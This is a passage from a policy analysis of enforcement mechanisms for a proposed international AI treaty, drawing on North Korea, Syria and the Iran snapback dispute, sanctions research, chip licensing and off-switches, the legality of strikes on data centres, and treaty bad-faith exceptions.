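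In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. The consortium supplying the country's oil suspended shipments the next month. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart its reactors, and the inspectors were gone by the end of the year. The penalty deprived North Korea of some fuel but led to the loss of international monitoring.

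North Korea also exploited the notice period. In 1993 it suspended its withdrawal one day before the three months ran out, and in 2003 it argued that only that one day remained. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring a full new notice period whenever a party suspends its withdrawal.

The 2006 sanctions on North Korea covered heavy weapons, nuclear technology and luxury goods. China voted for them but objected to the cargo inspections meant to enforce them (UN, 2006). Later rounds were far harsher, and South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korean exports fell by 86% in 2018. By then North Korea had tested six nuclear devices. It had about 60 warheads in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026)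 reports that the IAEA's head told its board in November that North Korea had expanded an older enrichment plant.

Enforcement has weakened as well. In March 2024 Russia, which had voted for the sanctions on North Korea, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*).

### Syria: a penalty that cost almost nothing

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under American and Russian pressure, Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its arsenal. By the following summer about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country. This was an impressive result for a threat that was never carried out, and Russia's help in arranging an alternative to the strikes was probably essential.

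The declaration was incomplete, however. AP (2026) reported that Syria listed 26 locations and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has reason to suspect about 100 more. The United States assessed in 2021 that Syria had used chemical weapons at least 50 times since joining, according to a statement carried by HSToday.

The Security Council had said in 2013 that it would impose measures if Syria didn't comply, but doing so required another vote. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions. That autumn Russia blocked three attempts to extend the mandate of the investigators who were identifying the attackers. Enforcement had again stopped at sanctions, and this time vetoes also removed an earlier step on the ladder, the finding of responsibility.

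Members of the OPCW then found a way around the veto. In 2018 they voted to let the organisation name attackers itself, and in 2020 its new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. On 21 April 2021 members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's treaty rights, DW reported. It was the organisation's first such suspension. Syria lost its rights to vote, stand for election and hold office there (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*).

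Moving the decision to the OPCW, where no state has a veto, made it possible to penalize Syria, but the OPCW had little to take away. Losing its vote there wasn't going to stop a government willing to use sarin. According to Syria Direct, the OPCW can't expel a member. That limit is sensible, because expulsion would have freed Syria from its duty to admit inspectors.

Force didn't end Syria's chemical weapons programme either, though it may have discouraged large sarin attacks. The United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian airfield in April 2017, three days after a sarin attack. A year later, after another deadly attack, it struck again with Britain and France. The American government concluded that Syria used chlorine once more in 2019.

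Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors into undeclared sites, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. According to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026), the OPCW restored Syria's rights in July, citing a "significant change in circumstances". The prospect of regaining those rights may have helped persuade the new government to cooperate, but Assad's government had ignored it.

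### How often do economic sanctions work?

Two famous failures don't show how often sanctions work. The best-known count, the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg, covers 204 episodes since the First World War and rates 34% of them successful.

They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the other side wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a partial concession with a substantial contribution from sanctions would qualify. Sanctions succeeded 51% of the time when the demand was modest, such as releasing a prisoner, but only about 30% of the time when the demand was a major policy change, and giving up a superintelligence project would be a very large change.

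Robert Pape challenged the count in 1997, using an earlier edition with 40 successes in 115 cases. He argued that force had settled 18 of the 40 and that the target had never conceded in another 8. He classed 6 more as ordinary trade disputes and 3 as too unclear to judge. That left 5 successes, or 4% of all cases. Elliott replied that she and her colleagues had never claimed that sanctions worked alone, and that governments often use them alongside military pressure.

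The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Pape's figure is the better guide to whether Arland can rely on sanctions alone. The higher figure is more relevant if sanctions are one step in a ladder and harsher measures would follow, although it can't separate the effect of the sanctions from the fear of those measures.

Both counts also miss many threats that worked before anyone imposed a penalty. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that the most successful economic coercion ends at the threat stage. In an invented example, Arland threatens 100 governments and 50 give in. It sanctions the other 50, and 15 of those give in later. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 30%, although threats and sanctions together worked in 65% of cases. Researchers now collect data on threats too. A dataset that Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi published in 2014 covers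 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions between 1945 and 2005.

The newer research is encouraging about stopping violators in general but discouraging about stopping determined ones. If Borland has ignored a clear threat, Arland already knows that Borland is determined.

Hufbauer and colleagues also advise against raising sanctions slowly, because this gives the target time to find new suppliers and rally its public. That advice conflicts with part of the case for an enforcement ladder. Arland could reconcile the two by taking its time to establish the facts and then imposing the main sanctions all at once.

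### Penalties inside the data centre

Ordinary sanctions work only if Borland's leaders change their minds. Some chip penalties could stop the training run whether they do or not.

| Penalty | How it could be automatic | What would weaken it | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Export licences lapse unless inspectors confirm compliance | Stockpiles, smuggling and domestic factories | Chip-producing countries that want to hold back a competitor |
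| Loss of supervised computing | Foreign data centres suspend Borland's accounts after an adverse finding | Chips that Borland owns | The host country, which could cut off ordinary businesses too |
| Chips that need several states' approval | Each chip stops when its licence expires | Older chips, tampering and domestic production | Any group of states large enough to refuse renewal |
| Mutual off-switches | The cluster shuts down if it misses a check-in | Secret clusters and removal of the switch | Either side in a crisis, or a hacker |

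Export controls start from a strong position. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. The MIRI draft would deny chips to non-members by default. It would also let the Council cap world production, so that a member couldn't stockpile chips and then leave. But China has its own chip industry, so the controls might only delay it.

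The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, expects the chips of countries outside the agreement to wear out and become obsolete. Wear would take a long time to matter. If a tenth of Borland's chips failed each year, it would still have half of them after six and a half years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the 90% of chips left after one year would do 2.7 times as much useful work as the full stock did at the start. Chip denial would therefore work only if the draft's ban on research held. The draft's ban on designing better chips would also slow the obsolescence that the team is counting on.

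Cutting off rented computing is quicker. A data centre in Arland could suspend a Borland company's access within minutes, and restore it just as quickly if the accusation was wrong. But the smelter in the running example contains Borland's own chips, so this penalty would not affect the run.

Requiring regular approval could stop the chips in the smelter. Suppose every chip needs a new digital licence each week, and the states that issue licences refuse them to any chip missing from the register. Borland's 10,000 chips would stop working within a week of disappearing from the register, even if nobody had found the building. If Borland had kept them on the register under a false description, Arland could raise the alarm on day 21 and the last licence would run out by day 28, two days before the 30-day run finished. A 30-day licence would not stop the run, because Borland could renew on the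 first day and complete it.

The number of approvals matters as much as the length of the licence. Suppose five states vote on each renewal, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing.

| Approvals needed to keep running | Chance of a wrongful shutdown per renewal | Friendly states that a guilty Borland needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.001% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 5 | 23% | 5 |

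Requiring three of five states to agree looks like a sensible compromise. The risk of error would be higher than 0.1%, since allies share intelligence and tend to make the same mistakes. Three states could also agree to shut down an innocent rival, so the treaty would still need a quick appeals process and compensation.

Such locks would have to survive attack by a government that physically holds the chips. Scher and colleagues think existing chips could be retrofitted in one to two years, but only if someone is already tracking them. Chips that Borland hides before the retrofit and chips from a secret factory would have no lock.

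Mutual off-switches, which would let two rivals, Arland and Borland, shut down each other's declared clusters, remove the accused state's veto. But in a crisis, Arland might use its switch first out of fear that Borland was about to do the same. The two could reduce that temptation by making the shutdown reversible and linking the switches, so that turning off Borland's chips also turned off an equal number of Arland's. Arland would then immediately lose computing power if it acted on a false accusation. The same loss might make it hesitate over a true one, but a few days of lost computing would matter little if it believed Borland was about to build a superintelligence.

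### How China answered a threat

The July 2026 exchange between Washington and Beijing gives some idea of how a large power responds to threatened AI sanctions. White House official Michael Kratsios said the Chinese company Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model partly by distillation, training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He also said Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, which, if true, shows one way companies get around export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and a trade blacklist would be "on the table" for such conduct. According to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*, Moonshot denied that distillation explained its model's performance.

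China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It accused American companies of distilling Chinese models and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused real harm, but also asked for more dialogue on AI. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that the ministry also pointed out that nearly 200 American startups had urged Washington not to cut off Chinese open-source models. China responded to new American tariffs the same day, and Semafor found that response much milder.

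The threat produced no public concession. In October the United States went further in a separate case and sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets. China again promised "necessary measures" without saying what they were, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that when the United States also told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, the ministry objected but still called for making good use of the two countries' AI dialogue.

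This is limited evidence about a treaty, because China had not broken any agreed rule on distillation and no neutral inspector had examined Moonshot. China would find it harder to dismiss the facts if a treaty set a clear limit and inspectors issued a report. It could still retaliate, and American companies that depend on Chinese models would still lobby against the penalty. Both make a government less likely to carry out its threat, as the accused state knows.

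### Is it legal to bomb a data centre?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". A state that defends itself must report to the Council at once.

The MIRI draft stretches the second exception to cover pre-emptive action, on the grounds that the danger would arrive too quickly for states to wait. This argument has some merit, because if a finished model could disable Arland's defences, a right to respond only after the attack would be worthless. Some lawyers accept that a state may act before an attack if waiting any longer would leave it unable to defend itself.

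Even they normally require an imminent attack. The classic test comes from a dispute in the 1840s over a British raid on an American steamer, the *Caroline*. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, said the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Borland's training run may be reckless, but Borland might be planning to sell the model rather than attack anyone with it. Experts also disagree about whether the model would be dangerous at all. If fear of a rival's technology were enough, many governments could justify a war. In 2004, after the invasion of Iraq, a UN panel examined the use of preventive strikes and concluded that "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

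When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. Scher and colleagues list more recent precedents, including the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, but these don't establish that such actions are lawful.

A treaty can't easily fix the problem. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter duties override other agreements, and a country that never joined the AI treaty hasn't agreed to anything in it. Members might consent to strikes in advance, but Borland would surely withdraw its consent once the aircraft took off, and lawyers would dispute whether it could. The written threat may also be unlawful, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, so is a declared readiness to use it.

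Treaty limits on the use of force can fail, as they did in Cyprus. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee let Britain, Greece and Turkey act alone if joint action proved impossible, but only to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey cited that clause when it invaded in 1974 after a Greek-backed coup. The constitutional order was never restored, and Turkish troops are still there. The MIRI draft also forbids permanent occupation, but it gives nobody the power to make an occupier leave.

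Legality aside, strikes have a mixed record. Research by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the 1981 attack led Iraq to start a larger, secret weapons programme. But Syria didn't rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. A strike on a data centre could similarly end one training run, or persuade Borland to hide the next one better. If Borland had nuclear weapons, the strike could also cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

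The lawful route to force is a Security Council vote, which might pass if the violator were a small country that none of the five permanent members wanted to protect. Against other violators, an agreed off-switch has a large legal advantage. If Borland accepted the switch when it signed the treaty, using it under the treaty's rules would carry out what Borland had agreed to, so Arland wouldn't need to claim self-defence.

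## What did the Iran nuclear deal show about automatic sanctions?

In September 2025, UN sanctions on Iran returned 30 days after three European governments complained to the Security Council. The governments used a procedure called snapback, under which suspended sanctions return automatically unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not block the sanctions with the kind of veto that had protected Syria. But the parties still disagree about who had the right to use snapback, and Iran, Russia and China maintain that the sanctions never returned. The complaint also reached the Council more than five years after the formal dispute began, and by then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

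### Thirty-five days, then thirty more

In July 2015 Iran made a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU to limit its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and provided for lifting six earlier resolutions against Iran. Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal contain its enforcement ladder.

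| Step | Who handles it | Time allowed | Day it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A joint commission of the participants | 15 days, or longer if all agree | 15 |
| Review | Foreign ministers, an advisory board, or both at once | 15 days, or longer for the ministers if all agree | 30 |
| Last attempt | The joint commission, with the board's opinion | 5 days | 35 |
| Notification | The Security Council | 30 days | 65 |

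Each side in the dispute would appoint one member of the advisory board, and the third would be independent. The board's opinion would not be binding. After day 35, the complaining state would decide for itself whether it was satisfied and whether the breach was "significant". Lawyers call this kind of provision a self-judging clause.

As a safeguard, paragraph 37 required the complaint to the Council to include "a description of the good-faith efforts the participant made to exhaust" the earlier steps, but nobody had the job of checking it. Resolution 2231 differs from the deal in a way that mattered a great deal in 2025. Its own paragraph on notifications doesn't mention the requirement, and the resolution only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures.

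Once a state had notified the Council, any member could propose a resolution to continue the relief. If none did so within ten days, the Council's president had to. The vote worked in the opposite direction from an ordinary one:

| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| The Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Keeping sanctions lifted |
| If a permanent member vetoes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
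| If fewer than nine of the 15 members vote yes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| If nobody calls a vote | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Snapback therefore made the veto useful to a state's accusers instead of its allies. One permanent member could use it to restore sanctions on an innocent state, whereas a veto ordinarily lets one member protect a guilty state from sanctions.

Sixty-five days was quick enough for Iran, because the deal's limits were meant to keep its breakout time at about a year. The same process would be too slow for the smelter. If Arland complained on day 21 of a 90-day training run, the sanctions would return on day 86. In the earlier example, Borland took a week to give in to sanctions, so it would finish the model before giving in.

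### When the United States left

On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and began restoring American sanctions, without first taking US complaints through the deal's dispute process. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

The ladder gave Iran little recourse against an American breach. Iran could complain to the joint commission, but its only useful remedy after that was to stop keeping its own commitments. If it had notified the Security Council of the breach, the wording suggests that the same 30-day clock would have started and Iran would have faced the penalty. In May 2019 Iran announced that it would stop carrying out some of its commitments. It had complied and lost much of the reward anyway, so it had less reason to believe that compliance would protect it.

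The United States then tried to use the mechanism of the deal it had left. On 20 August 2020 it notified the Council that Iran was in breach, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed the United States by name as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) replied that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant. They urged Washington to "refrain from any action that would only deepen divisions in the Security Council". The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) later quoted that line to them.

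Indonesia, which held the Security Council's presidency, said it could take no further action because members disagreed. Nobody put a draft resolution to a vote. In September, the United States declared that the sanctions were back. Almost every other government ignored the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew it in February 2021.

The Council had adopted nothing to stop the sanctions from returning, so their legal return depended on whether the American notification was valid. Snapback needs nobody's agreement after a valid notification, so the whole dispute becomes whether the notification counts, and nobody had the authority to settle that question.

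### A 15-day step that lasted for years

The E3 referred Iran's breaches to the joint commission on 14 January 2020. At the normal pace, they could have gone to the Security Council on 18 February. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the participants instead extended the first step on 23 January, then extended it indefinitely on 4 February. The deal put no limit on the number or length of extensions. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap back* (2020) suggested that the reference to good faith could help prevent abuse.

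But the E3 could have prevented any Iranian stalling by refusing an extension, which required consensus. The Procedure of the UN Security Council notes that they were widely reported to have started the process to preserve the deal, and completing it would probably have destroyed the deal.

In their notification to the Council, the E3 (2025) described commission meetings throughout 2020, a meeting of ministers that December, and negotiations in 2021 and 2022 in which Iran twice rejected a compromise. They sent it on 28 August 2025, 2,053 days after the referral. Over roughly the same period, Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium grew from 372 kg to more than 8,400 kg, including 409 kg enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The deal had limited the stockpile to 300 kg and enrichment to 3.67%.

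The deadlines could stop the accused country from delaying, but its accusers still had to decide to act. As with North Korea, other governments had time to impose a penalty but were reluctant to do so. The E3's patience made some sense while a compromise looked possible, but it became harder to defend as Iran's uranium stockpile grew.

### Bombs before the complaint

The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran the next day, starting a 12-day war. The United States, which had recently held direct talks with Iran, struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The E3, who say they took no part in the attacks, had not yet notified the Security Council, so force came before the main peaceful penalty.

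The deal's ladder bound neither attacker, because Israel had never joined and the United States had left. The UN Charter's limits on force still applied to both. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a frightened state stayed outside it, since the members' promises to inspect first wouldn't restrain that state.

The strikes damaged the nuclear sites but made verification much harder. Iran shut out the inspectors, DW reported, and the E3 (2025) wrote in August that more than 400 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% was unaccounted for. The bombing explains only part of the loss of access, although Russia and China blame it. Iran had been restricting monitoring since 2021, and the agency had already lost track of Iran's centrifuge production.

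The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. By that July, the agency had lost continuity of knowledge across Iran's declared nuclear facilities and judged that it couldn't restore it, according to a UN briefing transcribed in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. Even if Iran readmitted inspectors, they couldn't fully reconstruct what had happened while they were away.

### Thirty days in 2025

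Resolution 2231 and the right to use snapback were due to expire on 18 October 2025. Snapback took 30 days to take effect, so the E3 had to start it by mid-September. In August they offered Iran a limited extension if it resumed negotiations and addressed their most urgent concerns about its nuclear programme. When no deal followed, they notified the Council.

On 9 September Iran and the nuclear agency signed an agreement in Cairo on renewed cooperation. Russia said Iran had made serious progress on the European conditions. France replied that Iran still hadn't resumed cooperation in practice or revealed where about 450 kg of enriched uranium was.

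South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the required draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, then abstained on it. The draft failed on 19 September by four votes to nine, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for six more months of talks failed by the same vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

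The first draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. Snapback is therefore still untested in its hardest case, where most of the Council wants to continue the relief but one permanent member vetoes it. Governments would probably find sanctions restored that way even harder to accept.

The expiry date also gave the E3 less reason to wait and see whether the Cairo agreement worked, because they would lose their strongest penalty once that date passed. A treaty could avoid this by pausing the expiry while a complaint is pending.

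### Who had acted in bad faith?

The legal argument over snapback was about whether the E3 had completed the earlier steps and whether they had lost the right to complain through their own conduct.

On the first point, the E3 cited their January 2020 referral, which the deal's EU coordinator acknowledged the same day, and the years of meetings that followed. The British representative went further and told the Council that the resolution required only a notification.

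Russia made the opposing case in *Letter dated 11 August 2025* (Polyanskiy, 2025), which treated the deal and the resolution as one legal text, so that skipping a step in the deal made a notification under the resolution invalid. Polyanskiy argued that the joint commission had never decided to activate the dispute process. Paragraph 36 also doesn't specify when the countdown starts, which days count or how a dispute moves from one stage to the next. In Russia's view, the participants had to fix these gaps by consensus before anyone could begin the process.

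I think the E3 had a better argument than Russia on the wording. Paragraph 36 lets a single participant refer a complaint, and a consensus requirement would have let Iran block the process against itself. The reviews by ministers and the advisory board were also optional. The gaps are real, though, and nobody formally closed the step that the participants had extended indefinitely.

The second question is less clear. Iran's foreign minister argued that the E3 had given up their status as participants by supporting the June attacks, according to TASS's *Top Iranian diplomat tells UN, EU leadership that sanctions cannot be re-imposed*. Russia added that the E3 had kept sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023, and that a state can't claim rights under an agreement it is breaking. In a joint letter summarised by Security Council Report (2025), China, Iran and Russia also criticised the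 E3 for siding with the United States after it left the deal, and called the notification "null and void".

The E3 said they had consistently kept their commitments and had set up a special channel to help Iran trade. They had defended keeping the 2023 sanctions as a response to Iran's breaches. That may be a valid excuse, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that they had always complied.

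In March 2026, the United States blamed Iran for the crisis, telling the Security Council that Iran had refused ample opportunities to negotiate in good faith and admit inspectors, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. China answered that the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the deal, and had then joined Israel in attacking Iran before the latest talks ended.

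Iran's own use of the ladder is also disputed, so each side accuses the other of skipping steps. Russia says Iran spent a year exhausting the paragraph 36 process before it reduced its compliance in May 2019. The E3 say Iran first activated the process in July 2020, more than a year too late.

A rule that only a blameless party may complain might have left nobody able to use the enforcement ladder after ten years of this dispute, even though the rule sounds fair. A state that has formally left the agreement is a much easier case. A treaty could end that state's right to complain on the day it leaves, and let an independent official decide whether the other parties have completed the earlier steps.

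### Sanctions that some states don't recognise

The restored measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles. The UN's staff treated the measures as binding, told member states of their return and put the sanctions list back online. Russia says the staff had no authority to do this.

In March and July 2026, eleven of the Council's 15 members voted to hold meetings on Iran that Russia and China called illegitimate. Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The votes don't prove that all eleven fully apply the sanctions, and Liberia said in March that its vote didn't reflect any political alignment. Iran again said in a letter of 2 December that Resolution 2231 and everything under it had expired, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

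Although Russia and China couldn't veto the sanctions, they could obstruct the bodies supposed to monitor them. The Council's Iran committee had no chair and couldn't work. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported in August that members still hadn't agreed on committee leaders for the year. Russia and China also rejected eight candidates for the expert panel meant to investigate violations. The panel had never started work when they vetoed an extension of its mandate on 17 September, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

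Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how widely governments apply the sanctions. The United Kingdom accuses Russia of helping Iran evade them and of receiving Iranian-designed drones. France has said it will study how to ensure enforcement. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* mentions a monitoring team outside the UN as one possibility. Such a team could publish useful evidence, but the states it accused would call it partisan.

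The Iran deal made sanctions return automatically, but appointing the officials who monitored them, and renewing their terms, still required ordinary decisions that could be vetoed. The appointment of the WTO's appeal judges had the same weakness. If an AI treaty used snapback, it would need to restore the inspectors, their budget and the committee's chair automatically, along with the sanctions.

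### After the penalty has returned

Snapback restored all six UN resolutions on Iran at once, so Britain, France and Germany couldn't bring back only the arms embargo and hold the asset freeze in reserve. Any new UN penalty would again need nine Security Council votes and no veto. When the International Atomic Energy Agency's board voted on 9 September 2026 to refer Iran to the Council (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*), the Council had no automatic penalty left to use.

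The sanctions still have some bargaining value. In July 2026 France said the Council could consider lifting them once Iran had concluded and implemented a strong agreement. But lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, the United Kingdom or France could veto, so Iran can't be sure that cooperation would bring relief. Two rounds of attacks close to negotiations have made it less sure. Tehran Times' *Iran calls on US to end aggression, lift maritime blockade* quotes an Iranian envoy as saying in November that the attacks had created "profound distrust". I doubt that snapback caused the 2026 war, but it left fewer peaceful penalties to try first.

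An AI treaty could limit this problem by restoring sanctions in parts. If Borland refused inspectors, new chip sales might stop on the first day, cloud access on the third and machinery exports on the seventh. Each part would end automatically once inspectors confirmed that Borland had complied. The United States could already restore its own export controls without a treaty, so snapback would mainly help by bringing in other suppliers at the same time. Snapback still wouldn't recover the 10,000 chips Borland already had.

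As with the shared off-switches, a wrongful penalty is much more likely if any one state can start the process alone than if two or more must agree. The E3 acted together in 2025, but the resolution allowed any one of them to start the process alone.

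## Can a bad-faith exception be written without undoing the ladder?

A bad-faith exception can work if it depends on something the accused state has visibly done, such as turning inspectors away, but it fails if the accuser only has to declare distrust. In the Iran dispute, each side accused the other of bad faith, and each had some evidence. Under a loosely worded exception, both could have skipped any steps they liked.

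### What counts as bad faith?

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, and Article 31 requires them to interpret treaties in good faith. Neither article defines the term. Roughly, a state acts in good faith if it honestly tries to do what it promised, even where it could use a loophole to avoid doing so.

A state can break a treaty without acting in bad faith. Borland, for example, might miscount the operations in a training run and exceed the limit. It could also act in bad faith while meeting every deadline, such as by always naming its arbitrator on the last permitted day so that a forbidden run can finish.

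Tribunals presume good faith, so the accuser must prove bad faith. In the Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957, which lawyers often cite, France wanted to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees that fed a Spanish river, and to return the same amount further downstream. Spain objected partly because the works would let France cut off the water. The arbitrators said that they could not presume bad faith, and that no general rule stops a state from acquiring the means to break its promises. They also listed signs of bad faith in negotiations, including abnormal delays and disregard of agreed procedures.

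By that reasoning, 10,000 chips in Borland would not prove that Borland meant to cheat. A treaty can avoid a dispute over intent by banning the means of cheating, as the MIRI draft does with undeclared chips.

### The exception that already exists

General international law has a narrow bad-faith exception in Article 52(4) of the articles on state responsibility. Normally Arland must suspend its countermeasures once the violation has ended and a court or tribunal has the case. Article 52(4) lets it continue if Borland fails to carry out the dispute procedure in good faith. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Countermeasures* gives examples of such a failure:

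- refusing to help set up the tribunal;
- not appearing before it;
- ignoring an interim order, even one that isn't formally binding;
- rejecting the final decision.

Outsiders can observe all of these without knowing what Borland's leaders were thinking. The exception only restores Arland's right to retaliate without force, within the usual limits, and does not permit sabotage or bombing.

The exception's weakness is that Arland decides first whether Borland is obstructing the case, and a tribunal may review that decision only months later, if at all. Arland acts at its own risk, which restrains it somewhat, but if Borland has stopped the tribunal from forming, there may be nobody to rule on whether Arland was right. The exception also sets no time limit. The Commission's list doesn't include a state that attends every hearing and asks for two more weeks each time, although that state may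 be doing more harm than one that never attends.

A document of the International Law Commission records that in the 1990s its special rapporteur, who prepared the drafts, proposed letting either side start conciliation, arbitration or court proceedings once someone had taken countermeasures. Under this proposal, Borland could have contested the accusation without Arland's consent. The final articles left it out. At a meeting in 2000, a member of the Commission was disappointed that a new report called compulsory jurisdiction over countermeasures "hardly realistic". The report was probably right about what governments would accept, but an AI treaty could still give its own members the right to start such proceedings.

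### Emergency, obstruction and distrust

People use "bad faith" for several different reasons to skip a step. They need different evidence and justify different responses.

| Exception | What Arland claims | What could prove it | What it should permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | There is no time for the next step | How much of the training run is left | The mildest measure that can stop the run in time |
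| Obstruction | Borland is blocking the next step | A locked gate, an ignored order or an empty arbitrator's seat | Moving past the blocked step |
| Distrust | Borland never meant to comply | Its leaders' private intentions | Closer monitoring, or leaving the treaty |

Dishonesty and urgency can occur separately. A state can obstruct an inspection of a half-built data centre when nothing is urgent, or cause an emergency through an honest mistake in counting a fast training run. If a treaty puts both under "bad faith", Arland can use evidence of one to claim the powers meant for the other.

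The MIRI draft's emergency clause belongs in the first row because it depends on time. But Article XII also covers a state that "imminently intends" to start forbidden work, so the clause partly belongs in the third row too. Arland could act before Borland switched on a chip, based on what it believed Borland was about to do. The draft has no exception for obstruction, though this is the easiest of the three to check. In Article X, Scher and colleagues protect whistleblowers who come forward in good faith, but Article XII does not require good faith from a government that launches a strike.

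### Who judges a security claim?

Trade lawyers have argued for decades about "self-judging" exceptions, which a state judges for itself. Article XXI of the main treaty on trade in goods is at least partly self-judging, because it lets a WTO member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another international emergency.

In 2016 Russia made Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan detour through Belarus, and it banned some of them altogether. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia replied that the exception was entirely its own to judge, and the United States, which was not a party to the case, also argued that the panel couldn't review it. In the WTO's *Russia* (2019), the panel rejected that argument. It wrote that the exception was not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny", and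 it divided the decision up:

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Is there a war or another emergency? | The panel, on the facts |
| Which essential security interests are at stake? | The state, in good faith |
| Could the measure plausibly protect them? | The panel, which rejects only implausible claims |
| Is the measure necessary? | The state |

Russia won, although it had described the emergency partly as a "hypothetical question" to avoid disclosing information. The panel found this description just good enough because the situation was so close to war. A state further from armed conflict would have to explain itself in more detail. Arland, which is alarmed by the heat from one industrial building, would have to give a much fuller explanation than Russia did.

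The panel also held that it didn't matter who was responsible for the emergency, so Russia could rely on a crisis that included its own annexation of Crimea. An AI treaty should close that gap, or Arland could provoke a confrontation with Borland and then cite it as its reason for skipping the inspection.

The good-faith test was weak as well. The panel accepted that the 2016 restrictions responded directly to Ukraine's new trade deal with the European Union, but called this only part of the explanation. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the political from the economic*, found obvious economic motives for the restrictions and thought these cast doubt on Russia's good faith in applying them. A test that requires only a plausible claim will let through many claims with mixed motives. The panel was also slow, issuing its report 933 days after Ukraine's complaint.

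The United States lost under a similar test in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the United States defended on security grounds. The panels found that it had not imposed the tariffs in time of war or another international emergency, Fastmarkets reported in *US steel market expects no impact from WTO ruling*. The rulings took four years, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO panels reject U.S. national security claims for Section 232 tariffs*. Norway and Turkey are American allies in NATO, which made the security argument harder to believe.

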